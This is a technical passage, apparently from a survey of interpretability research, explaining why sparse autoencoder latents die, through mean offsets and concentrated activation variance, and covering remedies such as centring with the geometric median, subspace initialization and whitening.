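$$w_i \cdot x \;=\; \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, so only the signal depends on what the input contains.

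Suppose one dimension is about 1000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension has its pre-activation shifted by +10. Its encoder direction has unit length, so the other dimensions together add a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. This signal practically never reaches −10, so the pre-activation is positive on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10, so its pre-activation is always negative and the latent is dead.

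A weight of 0.01 is small for a random direction. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a typical weight is about 0.036, which gives a shift of 36 standard deviations. Only about 9% of latents have a weight so close to zero that the signal changes the sign of the pre-activation at least once in 100,000 inputs. About half of the other latents have pre-activations that are always positive, and the rest have pre-activations that are always negative.

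Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the outlier severity γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of the d standard deviations. In the example, γ is about 36. The offset can also be spread across several dimensions. Ten dimensions that average 316 each have the same effect as one that averages 1000, because they give the same ‖μ‖.

### The share dead by ReLU

The share of latents that are dead by ReLU follows from γ in four steps.

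1. **The shifts.** To draw a random encoder direction, take d independent standard normal numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, which is close to √d when d is large. The dot product of such a direction with the fixed vector μ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d.
2. **The signals.** The same argument applies to x − μ, whose squared length averages ‖σ‖². The signal therefore has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. The derivation also assumes that each latent's signal is roughly normal across inputs.
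3. **The point of no rescue.** A latent with a shift of −t survives if its signal exceeds t on at least one of N test inputs. The expected number of such inputs is N times the probability that a signal exceeds t. This number falls to 1 when t is C standard deviations of the signal, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 100,000 inputs, C = 4.26.
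4. **The share below that point.** A latent counts as dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the shifts, ‖μ‖/√d, gives

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension d cancels out, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold 3, with 384 dimensions, and to Evo 1, with 4,096.

Testing on more inputs only slightly reduces the predicted share of dead latents. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million raises C from 3.72 to 4.75, which lowers the predicted share at γ = 8 from 32% to 28%. A longer test window reveals many latents that fire rarely, but few latents with a large negative shift.

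The formula gives almost no dead latents when γ is close to zero, and the share approaches 50% as γ becomes very large. At that point the sign of the shift determines whether a latent is dead, and a random direction is equally likely to point towards μ or away from it. If the biases are zero, the share cannot exceed 50% for any set of activations. For each direction that gives a negative pre-activation on every input, the opposite direction gives a positive one, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either.

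In the widest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder, 65% of latents were dead. It used ReLU, and its recipe started both biases at zero, so this limit applies and at least 15 percentage points of the 65% must have died during training. The formula also has no term for width, so an offset at the start cannot by itself explain why the dead share rose from 2% to 65% as the autoencoders for that layer became wider.

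### The share dead under TopK

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent must also rank among the k largest on some input to fire. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signals can rarely change their order, so nearly the same k latents fire on every input. A latent has to reach the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. This threshold is t_k standard deviations above the average shift, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42.

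The rest of the argument is the same as for ReLU. A latent is dead if even its largest signal, about C‖σ‖/√d, does not lift it from its own shift to the bar:

$$w_i\cdot\mu \;<\; t_k\,\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt d} \;-\; C\,\frac{\|\sigma\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts again gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This share includes the latents that are dead by ReLU, since a latent that is never positive doesn't reach the bar either. As γ grows, it approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2% for k = 64 and n = 8,192, where only the 64 latents best aligned with μ ever fire. These are the predictions for 100,000 test inputs:

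| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in total under TopK | Live latents, of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | about 240 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |
| 30 | 44% | 99% | about 90 |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

The TopK formula is a good approximation only when γ is above about 3. At lower values, the signals also spread out the pre-activations on each input. This raises the pre-activation a latent needs to be among the top k, so more latents die than the formula predicts.

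Unlike the ReLU formula, this one depends on width. At γ = 8 with k = 64, increasing the width from 8,192 to 131,072 latents raises the number of live latents at initialization only from about 240 to about 370, so most of the added latents are dead from the start.

### How heavy tails rescue latents

Simon and colleagues trained on layer 24, the middle layer of ESM3, where γ is about 8. The formula predicts that 97% of latents are dead at initialization, but they measured 83%. The formula is more accurate for layer 9 of ESM3 and for AlphaFold 3, where γ is about 15. Both start with about 98% of latents dead, as predicted.

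Part of the error comes from assuming that signals are normally distributed. The largest of 100,000 normal signals is about 4.3 standard deviations. At layer 29 of ESM3, Simon and colleagues drew 5,000 random directions and found that the largest signal along each was typically 8.0 standard deviations. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations would be dead if the signals were normal, but at this layer a few extreme inputs push it above zero.

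Kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, shows where this happens. In ESM3, it is highest between layers 17 and 31, which include layer 24. The formula for latents dead by ReLU matches the measurements to within 1% in layers with almost normal tails, and predicts 5% to 9% too many dead latents where the tails are clearly heavier. Computing kurtosis takes a single pass over the activations, so it is a quick way to check whether to trust the prediction.

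Heavy tails probably do not explain the whole gap at layer 24. Replacing 4.26 with 8.0 in the TopK formula lowers the prediction from 97% to 92%, about a third of the way to the measured 83%. Layer 24 may have even heavier tails than layer 29. Alternatively, a few unusual inputs may lack most of the offset, so a different set of latents ranks highest on them.

### Tests on synthetic and real activations

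Simon and colleagues made synthetic activations with 50 dimensions so that they could vary γ without changing anything else. Each activation was a sum of 5 directions drawn from a set of 100, plus a constant in one coordinate. Raising the constant increased γ from about 1 to 50. The share of dead latents rose with every increase in γ (Spearman correlation of 1.0), and the measured share dead by ReLU closely followed the predicted curve.

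They then repeated the test with autoencoders 10 to 100 times as wide as the input and with k from 5 to 100. The dead share rose with γ in every combination. When they fixed μ and changed the amount of variation instead, the results fell on the same curves. This shows that, at least before training starts, the ratio matters and not just the size of the average activation.

Across the 454 combinations of real model and layer, γ had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 with the share dead by TopK. Simon and colleagues did not fit any parameters to the data. The relationship also held within model families, so the many differences between protein and language models can't alone explain it.

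The 454 points are not independent, since they come from only 19 models and neighbouring layers of a model tend to be similar. A rank correlation also doesn't test whether the predicted percentages are right, as the gap at layer 24 of ESM3 shows. γ is therefore better for judging which layers will have many dead latents than for predicting exactly how many.

### Measuring γ when token lengths differ

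Simon and colleagues rescale every token's activation vector to the same length before computing μ and σ. They do this only to measure γ, and train the autoencoders on the original activations.

The length of a token's vector has no effect on which latents fire at initialization. With the biases at zero, making a token 20 times as long multiplies all its pre-activations by 20, which changes neither their signs nor their order. But it does change γ. Suppose γ is 8 in a set of tokens of similar length, and every tenth token is then made 20 times as long. The long tokens raise the average, but they raise the standard deviations far more, so γ falls to about 0.5 even though exactly the same latents are dead.

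Real models differ a lot in how much rescaling raises γ. The median factor across layers is 5.3 for DINOv3-7B, 4.3 for ModernBERT-Large, 2.5 for GPT-2 and 1.1 for ESM3, whose token activations already have similar lengths. The largest factor in any DINOv3-7B layer is 16.9.

Without rescaling, the correlation between γ and dead latents within DINOv3-7B reverses to −0.61. The layers with the largest offsets also have the most variable token lengths, so their unscaled γ looks small. Rescaling improves the study's results, but the reasoning for it follows from how pre-activations work and does not depend on those results.

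### Mean-centring as a test of the cause

A correlation could have another cause, such as some other property of layers with a high γ. Mean-centring tests this. If the bias b starts at μ, the encoder receives x − μ, so the pre-activation becomes w_i · (x − μ). This removes the shift without changing the differences between inputs.

At initialization, centring reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3, without auxiliary losses. The share also fell to 0% at some of the worst layers in other models, from 91.6% at layer 1 of ESM2-650M and from 67.5% at layer 5 of ModernBERT.

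For each of the 19 models, Simon and colleagues also report the layer with the most dead latents left after centring. In 14 models, at most 2.3% of latents were dead even at that layer. The share was 73% in Evo 1 and 21% to 26% in DINOv3-7B, ESM2-3B, ESM3 and ProGen2-base. Activations at those layers of these five models vary in very few directions, a separate problem that centring doesn't fix.

On layer 24 of ESM3, centring left almost no dead latents after training, compared with about 25% for AuxK and 75% for no remedy. Rescaling each token to a length of √d, another common preprocessing step, left about 20% dead. The bias could in principle learn the offset during training, making centring unnecessary, but it learns very slowly when the offset is large.

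Centring also makes the share of dead latents less dependent on the learning rate. On synthetic data with γ = 40 and without centring, more than 84% of latents were dead at all but the highest learning rate tested, with or without AuxK. With centring, fewer than 6% were dead at every rate across a 100-fold range. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from choosing runs by their reconstruction error.

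Latents can still die during training, as may have happened in Naihin and Stambler's autoencoder for layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, whose bias started at the geometric median. A high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents even if all of them start alive.

### Why the geometric median is safer

The arithmetic mean can be a poor choice of centre. In most models, nearly all tokens have activation vectors of similar length, but in some models a few tokens have extremely long ones. If one token in a thousand lies 100,000 units from the others, it moves the mean by 100 units. Subtracting that mean gives the other 999 tokens an offset of 100 units that they did not have before.

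The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens. The mean minimizes the total *squared* distance, so distant tokens affect it much more. Even if almost half of the tokens had arbitrary values, the geometric median could not move arbitrarily far. Simon and colleagues compute it from a sample of just 500 tokens.

In 15 of their 19 models, the mean and the geometric median are nearly the same. In the other four, the mean is 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, and in three of those it also points in a clearly different direction. The table shows the percentage of latents dead at initialization in these four models, each at the layer where the choice made the most difference.

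| Centre subtracted | DINOv3-B, layer 3 | DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | ModernBERT, layer 16 | ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 87.6 | 55.1 | 34.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 91.7 | 59.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Geometric median | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In three of the four, subtracting the mean was worse than doing nothing. Removing an offset from typical tokens revives latents, and this result is further evidence for the proposed cause because it shows that adding an offset kills them.

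Trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, and the median of each dimension taken separately both worked about as well as the geometric median on these models. Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median partly because it doesn't require choosing how much to trim. They recommend it as the default starting value for the bias because it requires no extra computation once training begins.

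### Inconsistent use in earlier autoencoders

Centring is older than this explanation of why it works. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that their autoencoders failed on toy problems with a constant offset unless they had a learned bias at both the input and the output. They started this bias at the geometric median of the dataset. (Simon and colleagues describe it as the mean.)

Anthropic dropped the centring step in its April 2024 recipe. The encoder reads the activation directly, and both biases start at zero. The recipe multiplies all activations by one constant to give them a standard average length, but this scales μ and σ equally and leaves γ unchanged. Anthropic still reported under 1% dead latents. This may be because its research transformers had a low γ, in which case centring would have made little difference.

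In Anthropic's setup from January 2025, the decoder bias still starts at zero, but each latent gets its own encoder bias. The team runs a sample of the data through the autoencoder and chooses each bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, where n is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, that is about 7.6%. A latent with a large negative shift gets a large positive bias to compensate, so none start out dead because of the offset. The team thinks this is important for avoiding dead latents, although it did not test every choice in the setup separately. The autoencoder still has to learn μ to reconstruct the activations.

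Gao and colleagues also started the bias at the geometric median, but did not test how much this contributed to their low shares of dead latents. For each token, they also averaged the d numbers in its activation vector and subtracted the result from each number. This differs from centring, which subtracts each dimension's average over many tokens. If one of 768 numbers is always 1000 and the others are near zero, subtracting the token's average takes about 1.3 from each number and leaves the large one at nearly 999, while centring reduces it to about zero.

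These differences make older results harder to compare. Two autoencoders described as using the same sparsity rule, width and auxiliary loss may have started with very different numbers of live latents if only one team centred the activations. The effect would be small on a layer with a low γ and would grow with γ.

### Where the offset comes from

It is still unclear why some models have a much higher γ than others. Simon and colleagues note that earlier research traces outliers in transformers to the choice of optimizer and architecture. However, much of that work studies dimensions that spike on individual tokens rather than dimensions that are large on all tokens.

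One study has followed the offset through the training of a language model. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, were looking for a way to train models with 4-bit numbers, which large outliers make difficult. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 100 billion tokens and measured how much of the activations' overall size comes from the average:

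$$R = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\text{average of } \|x\|^2}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \gamma = \frac{R}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}.$$

The second equation holds because the average of ‖x‖² equals ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². An R of 0.9 corresponds to a γ of about 2, and an R of 0.99 to a γ of about 7. (Unlike the γ values of Simon and colleagues, R comes from activations of unequal length.)

Cao and colleagues found that R generally rose during training, most in the early and middle layers. Early in training, both attention and MLP blocks increased it. Later, most of the increase came from the MLP blocks, while attention mainly changed the offset's direction. In deep layers, the offset at first contributed almost nothing to the largest 0.1% of activation values, but by late in training it typically accounted for about 95% of their squared size.

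Training therefore produces most of the offset in this model. But this is a single small language model, and the results don't explain why training would produce a larger offset in ESM3 than in GPT-2.

Models may develop such outliers because they are useful. Transformers contain normalization layers that divide an activation vector by its overall size, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers in this way to rescale their activations, and that this helps training. When the researchers added other components to do the rescaling, they could train models with much smaller activations while keeping the standard Adam optimizer and the usual normalization layers. Differences in architecture might therefore lead to differences in γ, but it is unknown whether this explains the high values in protein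 and vision models.

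## How activations confined to few directions leave latents unused

Centring does not prevent dead latents in every layer. In an untrained autoencoder for layer 14 of Evo 1, it lowers the share of dead latents only from 96% to 73%. After centring, ReLU no longer zeroes any latent on every input, so the remaining 73% are dead because TopK never selects them. Simon and colleagues attribute this to Evo 1's activations varying little in most directions. Although the activations have 4,096 dimensions, 4 directions account for 99% of their variance.

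### Unequal contests

In the simplest case, centred activations vary along a single direction. Each activation is some number t times that direction, and each latent's pre-activation is t times its alignment with it. In an autoencoder with 8,192 latents and k = 64, the 64 latents with the largest alignments fire whenever t is positive, whatever its size, and the 64 with the most negative alignments fire whenever t is negative. Only these 128 latents can ever fire, so 98.4% are dead, even though the average activation is exactly zero.

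Real activations vary in many directions, but not equally. Let v_j be the principal components, the perpendicular directions into which statisticians split the variation of a dataset, and let λ_j be the variance along each. The variance of a latent's pre-activation across inputs is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_i\cdot x) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_i\cdot v_j)^2 .$$

When the λ_j are similar, activations have about the same variance along every unit-length encoder direction, so each latent ranks among the top k on some inputs. If a few λ_j are much larger than the rest, the latents that point partly along those components vary much more and outrank the others on almost every input.

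In Evo 1, the live latents have a median variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones, but variance doesn't fully determine which latents die. A latent with moderate variance can die if a stronger latent follows the same pattern, because the two peak on the same inputs and the stronger one always ranks higher. Low-variance latents can survive if they peak on inputs where the strong ones have middling values. Training revives some of the dead latents, but about 58% are still dead at the end.

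### Flattening the spectrum

Simon and colleagues tested the explanation by changing only the variances. They replaced each variance λ_j with λ_j^(1−α), where α = 0 leaves the activations unchanged and α = 1 gives every direction the same variance. As α rose, the share of dead latents in the untrained Evo 1 autoencoder fell steadily from 73%, reaching zero at α ≈ 0.6.

The directions don't need equal variance, then. At α = 0.6, a direction that started with 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much. Because the principal components stayed the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the uneven variances cause latents to die at initialization.

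A simpler rescaling works less well. Giving each of the 4,096 coordinates unit variance only lowered the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%. The dominant directions run across many coordinates, and rescaling the coordinates one by one does not remove the correlations between them.

### Two formulas for effective rank

Both of the main studies of this problem summarise the spread of variance by the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the activations really use. It is the exponential of an entropy:

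$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big),$$

where the p_j are the shares of the different directions and add up to 1. If r directions have equal shares and the others have none, the effective rank is r.

The studies calculate shares from different quantities. Simon and colleagues use the variances λ_j. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang and colleagues use the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations, √λ_j. Squaring makes large values much larger relative to small ones, so using variances gives a lower number for the same data.

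Suppose a layer has four directions with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, which gives an effective rank of about 2.2, or 55% of the space. Using the variances (100, 1, 1 and 1) instead gives an effective rank of about 1.2, or 29%.

The gap between the two formulas can be far larger in high dimensions. The variance formula gives Evo 1's layer 14 an effective rank of about 3. Suppose its top four directions shared 99% of the variance equally, and the other 4,092 shared the remaining 1% equally. The singular-value formula would then give an effective rank of about 1,400, a third of the space. Real spectra are less even, so the true value is probably lower, but variance can be severely concentrated even when this formula gives a moderate effective rank.

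Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable. Simon and colleagues do compare them, contrasting effective ranks of 3 to 31 in their worst layers with 1,000 to 2,400 in the attention outputs that Wang and colleagues studied. Their worst layers may well be more extreme, but this comparison doesn't show that. The preprocessing also differs. Simon and colleagues rescale every token's vector to the same length, while Wang and colleagues keep the lengths and drop only extreme outliers.

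### Early layers of protein and image models

Evo 1 is the only model in which Simon and colleagues found the problem at the middle layer they had chosen for training. In the first layer or two of four other models, many latents are still dead after centring. The table lists every model whose worst layer has an effective rank, by the variance formula, below 2% of the dimension. The shares of dead latents are for untrained autoencoders after centring.

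| Subject model | Layer | Effective rank, % of dimension | Dead after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 14 | 0.07 | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1 | 0.12 | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B | 1 | 1.22 | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L | 1 | 1.30 | 2.3% |
| ESM3 | 1 | 1.44 | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base | 1 | 1.44 | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 4 | 1.80 | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large | 1 | 1.85 | 0.5% |

Simon and colleagues suggest 2% as a rough limit below which centring leaves many latents dead. All five problem layers are below it, but so are three layers with hardly any dead latents. The measure also ranks the problem layers poorly. DINOv3-7B is nearly as concentrated as Evo 1, but its share of dead latents is only a third of Evo 1's. The measure is useful as a warning, but counting the dead latents in an untrained autoencoder is more direct and takes little more effort.

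In most of these layers, the mean offset causes more dead latents than the uneven variance does. At layer 1 of ESM3, centring alone reduces the share of dead latents from 98.9% to 20.8%, so the uneven variance accounts for only about a fifth of them. In Evo 1, the uneven variance accounts for most of them.

A few extreme tokens can make activations look concentrated when most of them are not. At layer 8 of DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounts for 96% of the variance between image patches, yet all 6,144 latents were alive in the BatchTopK autoencoders they trained there. The dominant direction comes from patches with extremely long vectors, the longest of which was 57 times the median length. On ordinary patches that direction is weak, so other latents can activate. Simon and colleagues rescale tokens to equal length before measuring the effective rank, which reduces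 the risk of overstating how concentrated the activations are.

### Attention outputs in language models

Wang and colleagues found a milder concentration in a much more common setting, the attention outputs of language models. They collected 10 million activation vectors each from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of models including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. By the singular-value formula, attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for the other two.

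Two other measurements at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B also show that attention outputs are concentrated in fewer directions than MLP outputs or the residual stream. Only 75% of the attention output's singular values exceed 1% of the largest one, compared with 100% at the other sites. The team also replaced each activation with its projection onto the strongest directions and checked how well the language model still predicted text. For attention outputs, 39% of the directions recovered 99% of the lost performance, while the MLP output and the residual stream needed over 95%.

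The paper's appendix reports exceptions. On computer code, the residual stream at the middle layer of Qwen3-8B has an effective rank of 2,000, below the attention output's 2,410. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has the lower effective rank on general text too, at 990 against 1,122 for the attention output.

Much of the compression happens in the last step of the attention block. Each attention head produces a short vector, and a matrix called the output projection maps the concatenated vectors into the residual stream. The heads' vectors together have as many dimensions as the stream, so they could only fill it if no two heads wrote into overlapping directions. They do overlap, and the output projection also shrinks some directions much more than others. (The attention autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* read the heads' vectors before this step.)

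### More dead latents at low-rank sites

Wang and colleagues then counted dead latents in the *Llama Scope* autoencoders over a window of 10 million tokens. Sites with lower effective rank had more dead latents. The attention outputs at every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers had especially many.

This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' view that dead latents are rare in the suite, especially since the later paper's five authors all worked on *Llama Scope* too. *Llama Scope* shows firing rates only for the residual stream, where dead latents are much less common, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

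The pattern does not depend on one set of training choices, since it also holds in the team's own autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the dead shares for 32,768 latents:

| Layer and site | Effective rank, of 4,096 | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
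| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

At every layer and every L0, the attention output has far more dead latents than the residual stream. With 128 active latents the residual stream has almost none at any width, while 15% to 65% of the attention latents are dead. (The 18.8% for the widest residual-stream autoencoder at layer 15 belongs to L0 = 64. At L0 = 128 it is 0.44%.)

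Within a site, effective rank explains much less. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ by under 1% in effective rank, but at L0 = 32 one has 45.7% dead latents and the other has 0.26%. Among the attention outputs, layer 23 has a higher effective rank than layer 15 but more dead latents at L0 = 64 and 128.

Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved and mention optimisation dynamics and competition between latents as possibilities, although in their conclusion they also call low rank "a key cause" of dead latents. The Evo 1 experiment supports the competition account, but its activations had a far more lopsided spectrum, and nobody has flattened the spectrum of attention outputs in the same way. The mean offset could also contribute. These autoencoders are trained on uncentred activations and start with both biases at zero, so a large mean at the attention output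 would kill latents whatever the rank. Repeating the runs with centred activations would show how much of the difference between sites remains.

### Active Subspace Initialization

If latents die because they start out pointing into directions that the activations barely use, a natural remedy is to start them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues propose Active Subspace Initialization, which works as follows:

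1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their average.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the sample. It gives the principal components, ordered from the strongest to the weakest.
3. Keep the first d_init components as the columns of a matrix V. The team mostly used 768 of 4,096.
4. Draw a random decoder direction d_i for each latent and project it onto those components: d_i ← V Vᵀ d_i.
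5. Set each encoder direction w_i equal to d_i, and train as usual.

Only the starting point changes. The loss and the activations stay the same, and latents can move out of the subspace during training.

The table compares the number of dead latents, out of 32,768, in autoencoders trained on attention outputs with k = 50.

| Subject model and layer | Plain TopK | With AuxK | With subspace initialization |
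|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

The new initialization removes most of the dead latents at all five layers, though AuxK leaves fewer dead latents than it does at three of them. Layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B has the worst result, with 16% of latents still dead. Wang and colleagues suspect that 768 components are too many for this layer, which has the lowest effective rank of the three. At layer 15, any number of components from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably.

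A control experiment shows that the choice of subspace matters. Initializing the latents in a random subspace of the same size gave worse results than ordinary initialization. On the residual stream of layer 15, where the rank is close to full, even initializing them in the strongest components helped little.

The method also fails when combined with training that starts with many active latents and gradually reduces the number, as in *Llama Scope*, although each remedy helps on its own. Wang and colleagues saw this with both TopK and JumpReLU. In the JumpReLU runs, they saw the latents drift out of the subspace early in training, before sparsity set in. As a workaround, they suggest training on a lower-dimensional version of the activations until L0 has come down, then folding the projection into the autoencoder's weights and continuing in the full space.

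### From 16,000 to a million latents

In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues varied the width of the autoencoders from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. They trained each one on 800 million tokens of the attention output of layer 15 and kept the other settings fixed. At 1 million latents, plain TopK left 87% of them dead. The average latent would fire nearly 500 times in the 10-million-token window, so the window can't explain a share that high.

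Subspace initialization alone reduced the share of dead latents but left many at the largest widths, more than AuxK did. The team then replaced the usual Adam optimizer with SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights and momentum only when its gradient is nonzero. With both changes, fewer than 1% of the million latents were dead.

Very wide autoencoders need a second remedy, which suggests that poor starting directions explain only some of their dead latents. Latents that start in a useful subspace can still die later, and this happens more often in wider autoencoders.

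### Whitening and what it does to the loss

Active Subspace Initialization changes the latents to fit the activations. Whitening does the reverse and reshapes the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Each centred activation is expressed in terms of the principal components and rescaled:

$$y_j = \frac{v_j\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j+\varepsilon}} .$$

The small constant ε prevents division by almost zero in directions that hardly vary. The autoencoder then takes y as input, and the inverse transformation maps its output back to the original activation space. Simon and colleagues found that, after whitening, there were no dead latents at initialization in Evo 1 or at the worst layer of any of their other models.

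The cost depends on where training measures the error. If it compares the whitened activation with its whitened reconstruction, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{white}} = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_j\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)^2}{\lambda_j+\varepsilon},$$

so an error in a weak direction counts for more than an equally large error in a strong one. In Evo 1, with a negligible ε, the 4,092 weakest directions hold 1% of the original variance but would make up 99.9% of the whitened variance. The autoencoder would spend nearly all its effort on them, and some of what they contain may be noise.

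Delisle and Tan measured a trade-off of this kind in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction dominates. Whitening lowered the reconstruction error outside that direction by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times its previous level. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the error outside the top direction by less than 2%.

Training can also undo the whitening before computing the error, so that the loss is the ordinary squared error and whitening affects only how the latents compete, the gradients and any sparsity penalty. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) describe this version in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and tested how accurately a single latent could identify a concept. Whitening raised the average accuracy from about 76% to 81% for both, but lowered the share of variance explained from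 81% to 77% with ReLU and from 84% to 79% with TopK.

It is unclear which loss produced those results. Simon and colleagues cite them as evidence that giving weak directions more weight improves the latents, which would require the whitened loss. Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the poorer reconstruction to giving all directions equal importance, which also fits the whitened loss better than the one they describe. They did not count dead latents, so their study doesn't show whether whitening keeps latents alive through training.

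A partial version might have smaller drawbacks. Since the dead latents in Evo 1 disappear at α ≈ 0.6, an autoencoder could keep some of the original differences in variance and still start with every latent alive. Simon and colleagues tested these intermediate settings only before training.

Subspace initialization would avoid the question of the loss, but it fails on Evo 1. With d_init at 768, the subspace still contains the few dominant components, and the latents best aligned with them still activate in place of the others. Simon and colleagues got a low share of dead latents only with d_init at 1 or 2. At 1, every latent points along the strongest component or directly against it. At 2, all the latents lie in one plane, so a dictionary of any width spans only two dimensions at the start of training.

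## How latents die and recover during training

An autoencoder can lose most of its latents during training even if all of them start alive, or recover many when most start dead. Latents die more easily than they recover, because a latent that doesn't activate on any input stops receiving gradients, so even one oversized update can kill it permanently.

### Learning rates and sparsity penalties

The learning rate controls how far each update moves a weight. If it is too high, an update that should make a latent fire slightly less can push its pre-activation below zero on every input. Simon and colleagues call this overshooting and say it can happen early in training.

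A large mean offset makes overshooting easier. Suppose again that one dimension of the activation is always about 1000 and that a latent's signal has a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the latent's weight on that dimension by 0.001 lowers its pre-activation by 1 on every input. Adam, the optimizer usually used to turn gradients into weight updates, typically moves a weight by up to about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest Simon and colleagues tried on real models, five steps in the same direction could silence a latent that had been firing on half of all inputs.

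There is little direct evidence on how the learning rate affects dead latents. Simon and colleagues write that changing the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90% on synthetic data, with or without centring. But according to the caption of the plot they cite, the share stayed below 6% in the centred autoencoders at every learning rate. Gao and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate partway through training, but they call this anecdotal.

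The evidence that an L1 penalty kills latents during training is clearer. Simon and colleagues trained centred ReLU autoencoders on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with four penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 0.1. The offset killed no latents at the start, but with the strongest penalty about 80% were dead by the end of training.

The loss function explains why. When latent i is active, the derivative of the loss with respect to its value is

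$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,(d_i\cdot r) + \lambda ,$$

where r is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Training lowers the latent's value unless 2(d_i · r) exceeds λ, which means that its decoder direction has to remove enough error to pay for the penalty. A random direction rarely does. In 512 dimensions, d_i · r is typically only about 4% of the length of r, and it is negative half the time. A new latent needs time to turn towards something useful, and a strong penalty can silence it first. Raising λ gradually, as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, gives it that time.

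### Why some latents fire only once in millions of tokens

Anthropic used a similar argument in its February 2024 notes to explain the "ultralow density cluster", the group of latents that fire extremely rarely but are not quite dead. In his replication, Neel Nanda had found that the encoder directions of these latents were almost parallel, but their decoder directions looked random. The shared encoder direction was the same in runs with different random seeds.

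Anthropic found that these rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons, which are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on those neurons but also large weights on others. The team hypothesizes that the rare latents never found a useful decoder direction, so each time one fired, the gradient pushed its value down and its weights on the other neurons shrank towards zero.

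The remaining weights all point the same way because they act like a negative bias. The autoencoder subtracts its bias b before encoding, so a neuron that hardly varies gives the encoder a nearly constant input. If that constant is −0.2, a weight of 3 on the neuron lowers the pre-activation by 0.6 on every input. Each downward push during training therefore lowers the latent's own bias and also strengthens its weights on these neurons. A mean offset shifts the pre-activation in the same way, but here training creates the shift.

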